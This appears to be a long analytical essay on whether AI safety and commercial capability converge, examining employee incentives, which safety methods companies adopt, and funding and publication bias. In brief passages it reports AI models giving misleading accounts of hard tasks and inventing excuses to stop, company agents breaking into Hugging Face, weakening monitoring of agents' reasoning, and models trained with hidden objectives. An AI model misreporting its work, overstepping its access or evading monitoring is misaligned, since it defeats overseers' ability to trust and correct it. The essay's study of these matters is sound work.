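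Some evidence comes from real negotiations. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Researchers asked each side which other districts were fair comparisons for setting pay, and found a self-serving bias in the answers that was related to breakdowns in bargaining. Respondents had real jobs and money at stake. However, as Autor points out, they may have answered tactically, and they were not randomly assigned to a side.

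Self-selection is a serious problem for estimating this effect in AI. Someone who thinks commercial AI work is incompatible with safety probably won't apply to a company that sells AI, while someone who thinks the two support each other may be eager to. Even if every employee of a company believed in convergence, the job might not have changed anyone's mind.

### The stakes of people who work on AI

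The most visible stake is equity. Employees who own shares in an AI company become richer if customers and investors believe that its safety work also improves its products. This gives them a reason to hope that the claim is true and to repeat it in public. Their private opinions don't change what their shares are worth, so equity affects private belief mostly because doubt might oblige them to resign and give up any unvested shares.

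Pay creates a similar incentive. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo's history of alignment research, one commenter thought a capabilities job would very likely pay ten times their current income, but had turned such work down because they thought it increased the risk of human extinction. Anyone who believes that capability work also improves safety can take the higher salary without having to weigh it against that risk.

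Status depends more directly on what people say. A researcher who tells colleagues that their safety project is really product development may lose goodwill, invitations and influence. The experiments with advisers suggest that this kind of loyalty can affect private judgement even when pay doesn't depend on it.

Many safety researchers trained in machine learning and enjoy it. If safety and capability converge, the work they like best, building and testing models, is also the responsible thing to do. A long pause in AI development would take much of that work away. Enjoyment of the work is a weaker explanation of why people enter the field, since anyone who only wants interesting machine-learning work can find it elsewhere. It may better explain why researchers already in the field prefer experiments on large models to research that needs no models.

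The wish to have done good could be the strongest influence on private belief, because people can satisfy it only by believing that safety and capability converge. Kunda describes research showing that people who act against their own attitudes tend to change the attitude to match the action, but mainly when they acted freely and could foresee a bad result. The change disappears if they get some other way to feel good about themselves. Many people at AI companies could easily have worked elsewhere, and have heard warnings that their work is dangerous. If the comparison holds, the motive to believe in convergence should be strongest among employees who take those warnings seriously, because their work conflicts with their concerns.

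Critics have the same kind of stakes. Someone who turned down a job paying ten times as much has a reason to believe the job was harmful, since otherwise the sacrifice was pointless. An organisation that raises money by warning about AI would find it awkward to announce that ordinary product development was solving the problem. A researcher known for predicting conflict between safety and capability stands to lose status if the two turn out to go together. The experiments found bias on both sides of a dispute, and they give no reason to think critics are exempt.

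### Two accounts from inside the field

Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, writes that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he went. In 2022 or 2023 he heard Sam Altman make a convergence claim, arguing that faster progress on algorithms would make AI safer by reducing a "compute overhang". This is a stock of computing power that developers haven't yet learned to use well, and which might later allow a sudden and dangerous jump in capability.

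Ngo says he reacted by "flinching away" from the possibility that he should stop taking Altman at face value. He changed his mind only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman might instead have changed his mind, but Ngo's account of his own reasoning is relevant either way. He had been unable to take the possibility of such a large contradiction seriously, so he never looked for evidence of one. This matches Kunda's account of how a wish can narrow a search for evidence from the start.

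Ngo's memory may have changed since then. Kunda cites an experiment in which people who had just been told that brushing their teeth was bad for them remembered doing it less often. Ngo now thinks that alignment researchers at AI companies went badly wrong, so he may remember himself as more timid than he was. His old downvote of a post about criticising AI companies is better evidence because it dates from the time, although he is still reconstructing his reason for it. His account makes it more plausible that motivated reasoning happens inside AI companies, but it can't show how common it is.

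Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at both OpenAI and DeepMind, acknowledged his doubts when explaining his move to the UK government's AI Security Institute. In a statement that Ngo quotes, he wrote that technical safety work in the companies improves safety and also speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it were correct in many cases, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day". He still defended the arguments after leaving, when his salary no longer depended on them. This is slight evidence that they are right, though Spamann's results suggest that a person can keep a former employer's point of view for some time.

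In 2023, Jan Kulveit's research group left ideas unpublished that included giving language models space to work through problems and building simple software around them to make them better at long tasks. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued these ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known. Instead, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," he wrote. He can't know how the group would have fared, and he has a motive to think the sacrifice was large. But the asymmetry in credit is hard to dispute, because only a published method gets users and citations.

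Even a reputation for integrity tends to go to people who first took the more rewarding job. Kulveit's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left on principle and then warned the public about AI. Kulveit argues that a more cautious Kokotajlo who had never joined would have struggled to get anyone's attention. He says readers also listen to Ngo partly because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

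Kulveit thinks that few people can keep refusing money and status for years, and that most come to believe the rewarding option is harmless or even helpful. He also worries about those who resist by letting fear of catastrophe overrule all their other motives, which he considers unhealthy and bad for conceptual research. Another commenter objected that at least one person in the discussion clearly did put preventing extinction ahead of money. Kulveit agreed that there were exceptions, and guessed that he knew tens of people who could weigh such arguments sensibly.

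### The survey that would measure it

No published survey seems to compare views on convergence by employer, so nobody knows how large the gap in AI is. A useful survey would ask about the six claims separately, because someone may reasonably believe that safety and capability research share methods but doubt that the market rewards safety. It would cover safety and product staff at AI companies, academics, people at nonprofits that criticise the companies, and former employees of each. It would also need to be anonymous and ask respondents roughly what share of their wealth depends on AI companies.

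A survey needs more people to detect a smaller gap. With about 36 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 50% against 20%, which is roughly what Spamann found among law students. Detecting a difference like the one between the auditors, 29% against 21%, would take about 460 people in each group. The largest companies could supply that many, but few nonprofits could.

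Surveying people once wouldn't separate the effect of the job from the choice of job. Suppose 70% of company researchers and 40% of academics agree that safety work improves products on average. If 60% of the company researchers already agreed before they were hired, and the academics' views haven't changed, then 20 points of the 30-point gap come from who joined and 10 from what happened afterwards. The survey would have to question people while they were students or applicants and again a few years later, because people asked to recall their earlier opinions might adjust them to fit their present ones.

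Even the remaining 10 points wouldn't all be bias, because employees see internal results that academics don't. Outside evaluators who have access to those results but own no shares would make a helpful comparison. The survey could also ask for checkable predictions, such as whether a company's next model will be both better at coding and harder to jailbreak than the last. If employees predicted more accurately than outsiders, their optimism would look more like knowledge. If they were consistently too hopeful, the size of their error would directly measure how far to correct their estimates.

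## Asking which safety methods companies adopt

Companies tend to deploy safety methods that also improve their products, so researchers tend to study those methods. This adoption filter would make the evidence cited about convergence lopsided even if nobody who spoke about it had a stake in it.

### How the list of methods gets shorter

Researchers propose many ways of making AI safer. Companies try some of them and deploy those that improve the product or barely hurt it. A deployed method then gets data from millions of users, a budget, and staff who write papers about it, while methods that no company deploys get far less of all three. Students who enter the field a few years later learn the deployed methods, and by then most people use "alignment" to mean those methods.

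AE Studio, while arguing for convergence, says that the major companies train their models on human and AI feedback because competition requires it, and not necessarily because they care about alignment. If that is right, the popularity of these methods shows that they are good for products, but it shows very little about methods that competition didn't require.

The filter may also affect what researchers choose to work on. *A rocket interpretability analogy*, a forum post, points out that the space race took 4.4% of the American federal budget at its peak, and that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, though the scientists could think of themselves as working on the moon landing. The post suggests that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has grown for a similar reason, because a company that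 can see inside its models can also find inefficiencies in them. Its example is Hyena, a design for more efficient language models whose developers drew on tests from interpretability research.

This gives companies a motive but doesn't measure how much of the field's growth the motive explains. One reply is that the same space programme also paid for spacesuits and life-support systems, which turned out to be nearly useless to the military, so a sponsor that wants one part of a field may end up paying for the rest.

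### What the filter does to a count

Imagine scoring every proposed method on its effect on safety and its effect on the product. Let both sets of scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, so that half of all methods help and half do harm, and let r be the correlation between the two. Among the methods that improve safety, the share that also improve the product is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. To see why, picture each method as a point on a chart with safety on one axis and product value on the other, and stretch the chart until the cloud of points is round. The quarter of the chart where both effects are positive becomes a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), out of a full circle of 2π. Since half of all methods improve safety, doubling the wedge's share of the circle gives the formula.

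If safety and product value mildly conflict, with r at −0.3, the share is about 40%. If they mildly converge, with r at +0.3, it is about 60%. A fair sample of 40 safety methods would usually be enough to tell these two worlds apart. A sample of deployed methods is much less useful:

| Safety-improving methods in the sample | Share that improve the product if r = −0.3 | Share that improve the product if r = +0.3 |
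|---|---|---|
| Every method that anyone proposed | 40% | 60% |
| Only methods that improve the product | 100% | 100% |
| Methods that improve the product or hurt it slightly | 80% | 86% |

If companies deploy only safety methods that improve the product, a researcher will find that every deployed method improves it, whether or not safety and capability converge. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this finding if they converge divided by its probability if they don't, is therefore exactly 1, so the finding shouldn't change anyone's confidence in convergence.

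Real companies are less strict, and the last row shows the result if they accept a loss of up to a quarter of a standard deviation. A deployed method is then about 1.08 times as likely to improve the product if the two goals converge as if they conflict, compared with 1.48 times in a fair sample. Five successes in a row among deployed methods therefore provide about as much evidence of convergence as one success from a fair sample.

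The missing information is how many methods companies dropped. Of every 100 methods that would have improved safety, the strict rule discards about 60 if the goals conflict and about 40 if they converge. An outsider who can't get that number could instead take everything a company deployed to improve its product, including changes nobody thinks of as safety work, and measure how each affected safety. About 60% will have improved safety if the goals converge, and about 40% if they conflict. The company's choices don't distort this comparison, because it chose on product value alone.

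A more conscientious company could create the opposite illusion. Suppose it adds each method's safety score to its product score and deploys the methods with the highest totals. A method that scores low on one measure must score high on the other to be deployed, so the safest deployed methods will tend to help the product least. If the two scores have a correlation of +0.3 across all methods and the company deploys the top half, the correlation among the deployed methods is about −0.19. If it deploys only the top tenth, the correlation falls to about −0.52. A critic who surveyed this company's safeguards would find a trade-off produced by the company's selection.

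### What happened to particular methods

RLHF is the clearest example of a safety method that lasted, having made chatbots far more pleasant to use. Anthropic later replaced much of the human rating with AI feedback, using a technique called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, and a model judges answers against them. This is commercially attractive because a model rates answers faster and more cheaply than people do. A deployed method also has more chances to lead to others, as Constitutional AI did. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic used a similar process to build a later safeguard.

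Step-by-step supervision rewards a model for each sound step of its reasoning as well as for a correct answer. The safety argument for it is that a model rewarded only for results may reach them by means nobody would approve of. AE Studio's example is Step-KTO, a 2025 method with a measured gain in mathematical accuracy but no figure for how much easier the reasoning became to follow. Good and bad steps are fairly easy to tell apart in mathematics, so success there is weak evidence that the method could supervise an AI agent running a business.

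Geoffrey Irving's idea of debate between AI systems was less successful. In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes it as one of three related ideas for supervising very capable systems circulating around 2018. The other two were Paul Christiano's "iterated amplification", which would combine many systems trained to imitate people, and Jan Leike's "recursive reward modelling", which would use AI assistants to help people judge the work of stronger AI. According to Ngo, the inventors' practical work went almost immediately into RLHF instead. He thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capability would have done almost all of the same work.

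That looks like the adoption filter, but nobody has shown that debate made systems safer and products worse. Irving has recalled that his team struggled to get language models to follow instructions at all, so debates between them may have been premature. Ngo agrees with critics who say that amplification hides the hard part of the problem in how the combined systems interact. A company that cared only about safety might have dropped it too. A related idea is still in use at Elicit, whose customers want research they can check step by step.

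Companies sometimes adopt one part of a safety project and drop another. In 2021 John Schulman of OpenAI was working on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, roughly on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined him. Someone on the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback, but OpenAI left out browsing, which was unreliable. The argument about honesty had depended on that feature. OpenAI later added browsing to ChatGPT, so in this case selection only delayed it.

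The adoption filter could explain all these histories, but so could the simpler explanation that companies drop whatever doesn't work yet. A better test is whether companies adopt a safeguard that works, costs money and does nothing for the ordinary customer.

### Safeguards that companies deployed at a cost

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers filter what users send to Claude and what Claude sends back, blocking material such as instructions for making chemical weapons. They don't help users with ordinary tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

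An early prototype resisted attack well, but it refused too many harmless questions and used a lot of computing power. Anthropic, which was applying the adoption filter itself, described it fairly when it wrote that a system with these problems "might be safer, but also might not be practical to deploy". Its engineers then reduced both problems. Of 10,000 artificial attempts to trick Claude into giving harmful answers, 4.4% succeeded against the improved version, compared with 86% when Claude had no classifiers. This version needed 23.7% more computing power and made Claude refuse about one more harmless request in every 260, although Anthropic couldn't distinguish the increase in refusals from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic acknowledged that the extra computing made its models more expensive to use and that the refusals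 frustrated users.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the latest version, which uses much less computing. A lightweight check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more computing. The refusal rate on real traffic is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The paper also reports a fortyfold reduction in computing, but this is relative to a baseline version of the new system, so it can't be applied to the old 23.7%. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security, puts the latest version's computing overhead at about 1%. The company has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, since it tells readers that these classifiers aren't trained on their organisation's data.

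Anthropic began protecting its strongest Claude models with classifiers of this kind in 2025, when they still added noticeable overhead. This disproves the claim that companies deploy only what improves the product. A looser claim, that they deploy what helps the product or barely hurts it, fits the evidence better. Anthropic doubted that the prototype was practical because of its high overhead, and it kept working on the safeguard until the overhead was close to zero.

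Whether the classifiers count as an alignment tax depends on the comparison. Anthropic's safety policy allows it to release a model that could help people make such weapons only if its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Using the classifiers leaves Anthropic worse off commercially than releasing the same model unprotected, but much better off than not releasing it. Anthropic wrote the policy itself and deserves some credit for that. But its use of the classifiers can't show that it would spend as much on a safeguard that didn't allow it to release anything.

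The drop in overhead also poses a problem for critics of convergence. If Anthropic had given up after the prototype, the classifiers would have been remembered as a method with high overhead. Companies usually work to reduce a method's overhead only after deciding that they want it, so the methods they drop early look more burdensome than they might have become. A critic who obtained the full list of dropped methods, with the overhead of each when the company abandoned it, would overestimate the conflict between safety and capability.

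### Problems that leaders can't see

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow a system's deployment while the problem appears unsolved. For example, leaders can easily see why a chatbot shouldn't explain how to make a chemical weapon. Illegible problems are obscure or fall into a common blind spot, so leaders may well allow deployment without a solution. Dai acknowledges that legibility is a spectrum.

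His examples of legible problems include a model that says it wants to cause human extinction and one that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. His list of candidate illegible problems, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy if people are going to rely on them for safety research.

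Dai argues that, for someone trying to prevent human extinction, working on highly legible problems has low or even negative value. Each solution removes a reason for leaders to wait, so very powerful AI arrives sooner, leaving less time to solve the illegible problems. Making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then hold back until somebody solved it.

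A company may deploy a safety method because it improves the product or because it addresses a danger that the company's leaders feel unable to ignore. Neither reason applies to work on a danger that customers and leaders don't notice, so a survey of deployed methods will include very little of that work. Such a survey is therefore a poor basis for any claim about AI safety as a whole.

Several of Dai's readers doubted that legible problems stop anyone from deploying AI systems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will deploy a system despite its legible problems, solving them doesn't speed up deployment, and Dai's objection to solving them no longer holds. Dai replied that his argument would then apply to whichever problems do delay deployment.

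This reply keeps the argument's logic but narrows its scope. Constitutional classifiers are one of the clearer cases where the argument applies, because Anthropic's policy makes some releases depend on such safeguards. By Dai's reasoning, a cheaper and better classifier could do harm by letting Anthropic release a more dangerous model sooner. By contrast, another reader thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would delay a model because the written specification of how Claude should behave was mediocre. If so, improving the specification makes the model safer without speeding up its release.

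### Whether commercially useful safety work adds much

In the same discussion, Raymond Arnold condensed Dai's argument while suggesting punchier titles for the post. He said legible problems aren't the bottleneck because people are more likely to solve them by default before AI becomes truly dangerous, so working on them "shortens timelines without much gain".

Faults that customers complain about are among the most legible problems. Arnold's summary therefore implies that safety researchers add little when they work on something companies will pay for. If so, people who cite convergence to justify their own safety research weaken their case, because the more a method helps products, the less anyone needs a safety researcher to develop it.

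Mawby and Landes (2026), in *AI safety needs startups*, argue that work won't necessarily happen without you just because there is money in it. They point out that people could pay for things online in the 1990s, but nobody offered a payment service that programmers found easy to use until Stripe did in 2010. Getting a safety product to market even six months sooner could matter a great deal if AI is advancing quickly. Mawby and Landes both have a stake in this argument, since Mawby is building an AI safety company and Landes works for BlueDot, which runs a programme for people starting them. Their evidence also has a selection effect, because market gaps that somebody fills within a month don't become well-known examples.

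They also call revenue a "reality check" that tells a company when it is working on the wrong problem. This is reasonable for faults that customers notice, but for other dangers it makes adoption the test of whether a problem is real. If a startup abandons a problem because nobody will pay for a solution, it has learned that demand is lacking, but the problem may still be dangerous. Mawby and Landes accept that the world needs some safety work that businesses won't currently buy.

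AI products give some evidence of how quickly companies fix faults by default. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often produced extremely misleading work on very hard tasks, and sometimes made up nonsensical excuses for stopping early. Customers would pay to be rid of this, yet it was still happening in April 2026. The report rests mostly on one researcher's experience, and Redwood's AI safety research matters more if such faults are serious. But this fault could plausibly outlast others, since customers can't easily complain about misleading work on tasks that are too hard for them to check.

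A small calculation shows how much Arnold's point might matter. Suppose a safety method will be useful for five years, and there is a 90% chance that a company would develop it anyway, half a year later than outside researchers could. In nine cases out of ten the researchers gain only that half year, and in the tenth they gain all five, so on average their work adds 0.95 years of use:

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95

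That is less than a fifth of what the researchers would claim if they ignored what the company would have done anyway. Suppose instead that a method is bad for the product, so no company would ever develop it. Outside researchers can then take credit for the full five years, but only if a company uses their work. If the chance of that is 20%, the average gain is one year. The figures are invented, but they show why commercial value has two opposite effects on a researcher's contribution. It makes companies more likely to do the work themselves, but also more likely to use it if someone else does it.

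Marius Hobbhahn, in *The case for AGI safety products*, emphasises the second effect. He argues that in some areas of safety, the incentives from customers are now close to the incentive to reduce extreme risks. He compares the field to solar power, which relied first on university research and later on large-scale manufacturing. His organisation, Apollo Research, is building safety products, so he gains if funders and customers accept his argument. But he limits the claim to certain areas, so others can check it one area at a time.

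Dai attributes a deeper objection to Christiano, that solving a legible problem can be a prerequisite for solving a less legible one. Researchers may have to learn to align today's models before they can align much more capable ones. Dai questions how promising the existing plans for that later step are, and asks whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on. Each is defending the kind of problem he has spent years on, which is RLHF for Christiano and the philosophical side of AI safety for Dai. Another reader added that problems become easier to solve once researchers can demonstrate them in experiments, which is also when they become legible. If that is right, avoiding legible problems would often mean avoiding the ones researchers can make progress on.

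*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recognises that alignment work is important both commercially and for safety. It advises governments and other institutions acting in the public interest to focus their support on alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse. Such a funder should ask how likely companies are to develop a method themselves, and how likely they are to use it if someone else develops it. Funders get the best value from methods that companies wouldn't develop but would use, such as a safeguard that takes years to design but costs almost nothing to run.

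## Asking what was funded and what was published

A safety method can be missing from the evidence even if no company rejected it. Perhaps nobody funded a study of it, or somebody did and the results were never published. Medical researchers have measured how funding affects published findings far more thoroughly than anyone has in AI, so their figures are a useful starting point.

### What sponsorship does in medicine

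Most reports of clinical trials state who funded them, so researchers can compare trials that a manufacturer paid for with trials it didn't. Lundh and colleagues (2017) pooled 75 papers that made such comparisons. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published their review as *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The 75 papers compared more than 8,000 trials in total, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

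Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.17 to 1.37. If 60 in 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 in 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

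The evidence on harms was very limited. Only four papers compared how sponsored and independent studies reported side effects, and the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsored studies might therefore report reassuring findings anywhere from roughly a third less often to nearly three times as often as independent ones.

The sponsored studies did about as well as independent ones on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that the usual checks miss whatever causes the difference. For example, a sponsor can compare its drug with a weak rival, or pay for a trial only when it expects success, and the trial will still look sound. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to agree with their results, which is a good reason to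 read the results first.

More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. When industry was the only funder, 92% of trials favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% when other funders also contributed. The first percentage is only 1.15 times the second, although the paper's odds ratio of 2.9 makes the difference sound much larger than Cochrane's figures. Doctors may cite a trial more often when the treatment works, so both percentages are probably higher than among trials in general.

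These ratios don't apply directly to AI. A drug trial usually tests a product against a main outcome that the researchers chose in advance. A convergence claim involves two outcomes, safety and capability, and an AI company often decides how to measure both. Medicine also has public registries where researchers describe a trial before they run it, while AI research has no general equivalent. An AI company therefore has more room than a drug company to influence what gets published, and the bias could be larger. The medical evidence mainly shows that a collection of studies can be lopsided even if each one passes the standard technical checks.

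### Company money in AI research

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched for company funding in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with such funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year covered. These figures are minimums, because authors sometimes forget to name a funder and a company's own researchers may have no grant to acknowledge.

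Company-funded papers made up about 10% of the total but, judging from average citation counts, received about 22% of the citations. Someone who reads only the best-known work on a topic will therefore tend to see about twice as much company-funded research as someone who picks papers at random.

Two of the paper's other findings are weaker than they sound. Its full title says that company-funded research is more insular, meaning that it mostly cites other company-funded research, but in the paper's results, publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own groups even more. Gnewuch and Ruas also write that the type of funding explains 13.3% of the variation in citations, but they seem to have misread a correlation of 0.133, which would explain less than 2%.

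Gnewuch and Ruas measured how often people cite company-funded papers, not whether the findings suit the company. No published study seems to have done for AI safety what Cochrane did for medicine. Anyone who tried would have to separate researchers with a stake from those without one, which could be difficult. An earlier study that Gnewuch and Ruas cite found that 59% of papers on ethics and social effects in top AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company.

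A funder can change a field without changing any researcher's mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views or methods already suit it, without interfering in their work. In the paper's medical example, drug companies supported only researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and many of those researchers became leaders in the field because of that support.

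Funding could skew the AI safety literature in the same way. Suppose 50 researchers work on safety methods that help products and 50 work on methods that don't. If company grants let the first group publish twice as many papers as the second, the first group will write two-thirds of the literature, even though nobody has changed their opinion or misreported a result.

Researchers can also apply a stricter standard to evidence of harm than to evidence of benefit. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two studies of Facebook involving Meta. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.) A later collaboration with academics found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who stopped using the platform, with a p-value of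 0.015. After the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076, and they treated the effect as not significant, though it would have met the 0.1 threshold Meta used in the well-being study. Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, but doing it only when looking for harm makes a product look better than it is.

Disclosure is also incomplete. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people who have received its grants or fellowships, but a search found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged its money. These numbers aren't directly comparable, since one person may write several papers or none. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also came across many cases of academics who hadn't declared their ties.

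Nearly all of these examples concern social media. They show that a technology company can influence research on its products in these ways, but they are only an analogy for research on AI safety.

### The safety topics that companies publish on

Counts of companies' own papers bear more directly on the question. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways of using human feedback and 24% were about interpretability. Only 3% dealt with unlearning, which means deliberately making a model worse at dangerous tasks, and none dealt with controlling a model that might be working against its developers.

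We would expect roughly this pattern if companies prefer to publish safety research that helps their products. Human feedback made chatbots more useful, while unlearning only removes abilities. Interpretability fits this explanation less well because its commercial benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives.

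The count is also out of date. Delaney and colleagues expected slow progress, without outside funding, on "model organisms", which are models deliberately built with a flaw so that researchers can study it. In 2025 Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a prominent example. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged other teams to discover it. A gap in what companies publish may therefore only mean that they haven't got to the topic yet.

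Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) made a larger count, running to March 2025, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They compared five companies with six American universities and found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The subject made up 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 12% of the universities'. But companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Only 4% of their generative AI papers dealt with high-risk uses, or with problems such as misinformation and persuasion that matter most once people are using a model. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect, though the universities' share was only 6%.

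The universities published more than twice as many generative AI papers as the companies, but the two groups published nearly the same number on hallucinations and other errors, 28 and 24. The topic therefore made up about twice as large a share of the companies' output as of the universities'. On misinformation, the universities published 53 papers and the companies eight, so the companies' share was only about a third of the universities'. Commercial incentives may explain the difference, since customers complain when a model misinforms them but may be satisfied with one that helps them misinform other people.

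Other topics don't fit this pattern. Companies and universities gave almost equal shares to a group of topics that included flattery, persuasion and addictive features. The numbers are also very small and depend on which keywords appeared in titles and abstracts. Strauss and colleagues also have a stake in the findings, because they work for a project that wants companies to give outside researchers more access to data, and evidence of neglect supports their case.

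### Donors with money in AI companies

Some of the largest philanthropic donors to AI safety have also invested in AI companies, so philanthropy may not be a neutral alternative to company funding. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic employees who sell their shares could become another major source of money for safety research.

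A donor with shares in Anthropic gains if investors believe that safety makes AI products sell better, and even a donor who plans to give all the profit away will have more to give. But we can't infer from this what such donors want to hear from the people they fund. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, even though a pause was unlikely to help his investment.

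Some of this money goes to people who distrust the companies' influence. Jan Kulveit's group, which left its ideas for improving language models unpublished in 2023, has received around $2 million, according to a commenter in the discussion of *What just happened?*. Most of it came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and, more recently, from Coefficient Giving. Kulveit replied that his account of the group's money troubles applied mainly to 2023–25 and that its funding had since increased.

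The way donors structure grants may affect the evidence more than their investments do. Another commenter thought that Coefficient Giving's small grants and the field's short training programmes push newcomers to start building things on about their third day, when many would do better to read for six weeks first. If so, donors are favouring quick experiments on existing models, the kind most likely to reveal faults that customers also notice.

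Donors can also bias the evidence against convergence. A donor who heeds Delaney and colleagues' warning about duplicating companies' research will look for safety work with little commercial value. The resulting papers will contain many examples of safety work that doesn't help products, but only because the donor selected for such work.

### What companies keep back

Once a study is finished, its authors may still need permission to publish it. Google DeepMind made that permission harder to get as competition increased. In April 2025 Heikkilä and Morris reported in the Financial Times that the company was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. A person close to DeepMind said the changes were meant to help researchers, who had been frustrated at spending time on papers that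 would never be approved. The person added that the company still published hundreds of papers a year.

Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023. They mention the reported secrecy as a possible reason, but also note that DeepMind had changed from a pure research laboratory into the maker of Google's Gemini models.

These rules covered generative AI in general, so they are mostly an analogy for safety research. A more relevant case came from an employee who told the Financial Times that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked like retaliation. An embarrassing result can still support convergence. If Gemini was worse than a rival at both safety and capability, the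 unpublished comparison would have been weak evidence that the two go together.

The case of OpenAI's economic research team is only an analogy, because the team studied AI's effect on jobs and the economy. WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two people had left the team amid complaints that the company had become reluctant to publish bad news. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was caught between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI responded that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope.

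Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, made a similar complaint about research on the dangers of AGI. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish such work, and that the communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo was well placed to know, but he had left because he disagreed with the company. He also gave Fortune a general impression rather than a list of blocked papers.

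An older dispute at Google concerned a paper about the risks of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract it. Google maintained that she had resigned and that the paper ignored relevant research. The case concerns AI safety only in a broad sense, because the paper was about issues such as bias and environmental impact, not systems that pursue the wrong aims.

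The most direct dispute over safety research came in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was on the company's safety team, and the other two worked on alignment. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let a Redwood Research employee and staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study the models' behaviour at its offices for six days. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, Korbak had said publicly that he was the outside researchers' technical contact.

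The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak, who wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean the company thought he had leaked its intellectual property, and he denied doing so.

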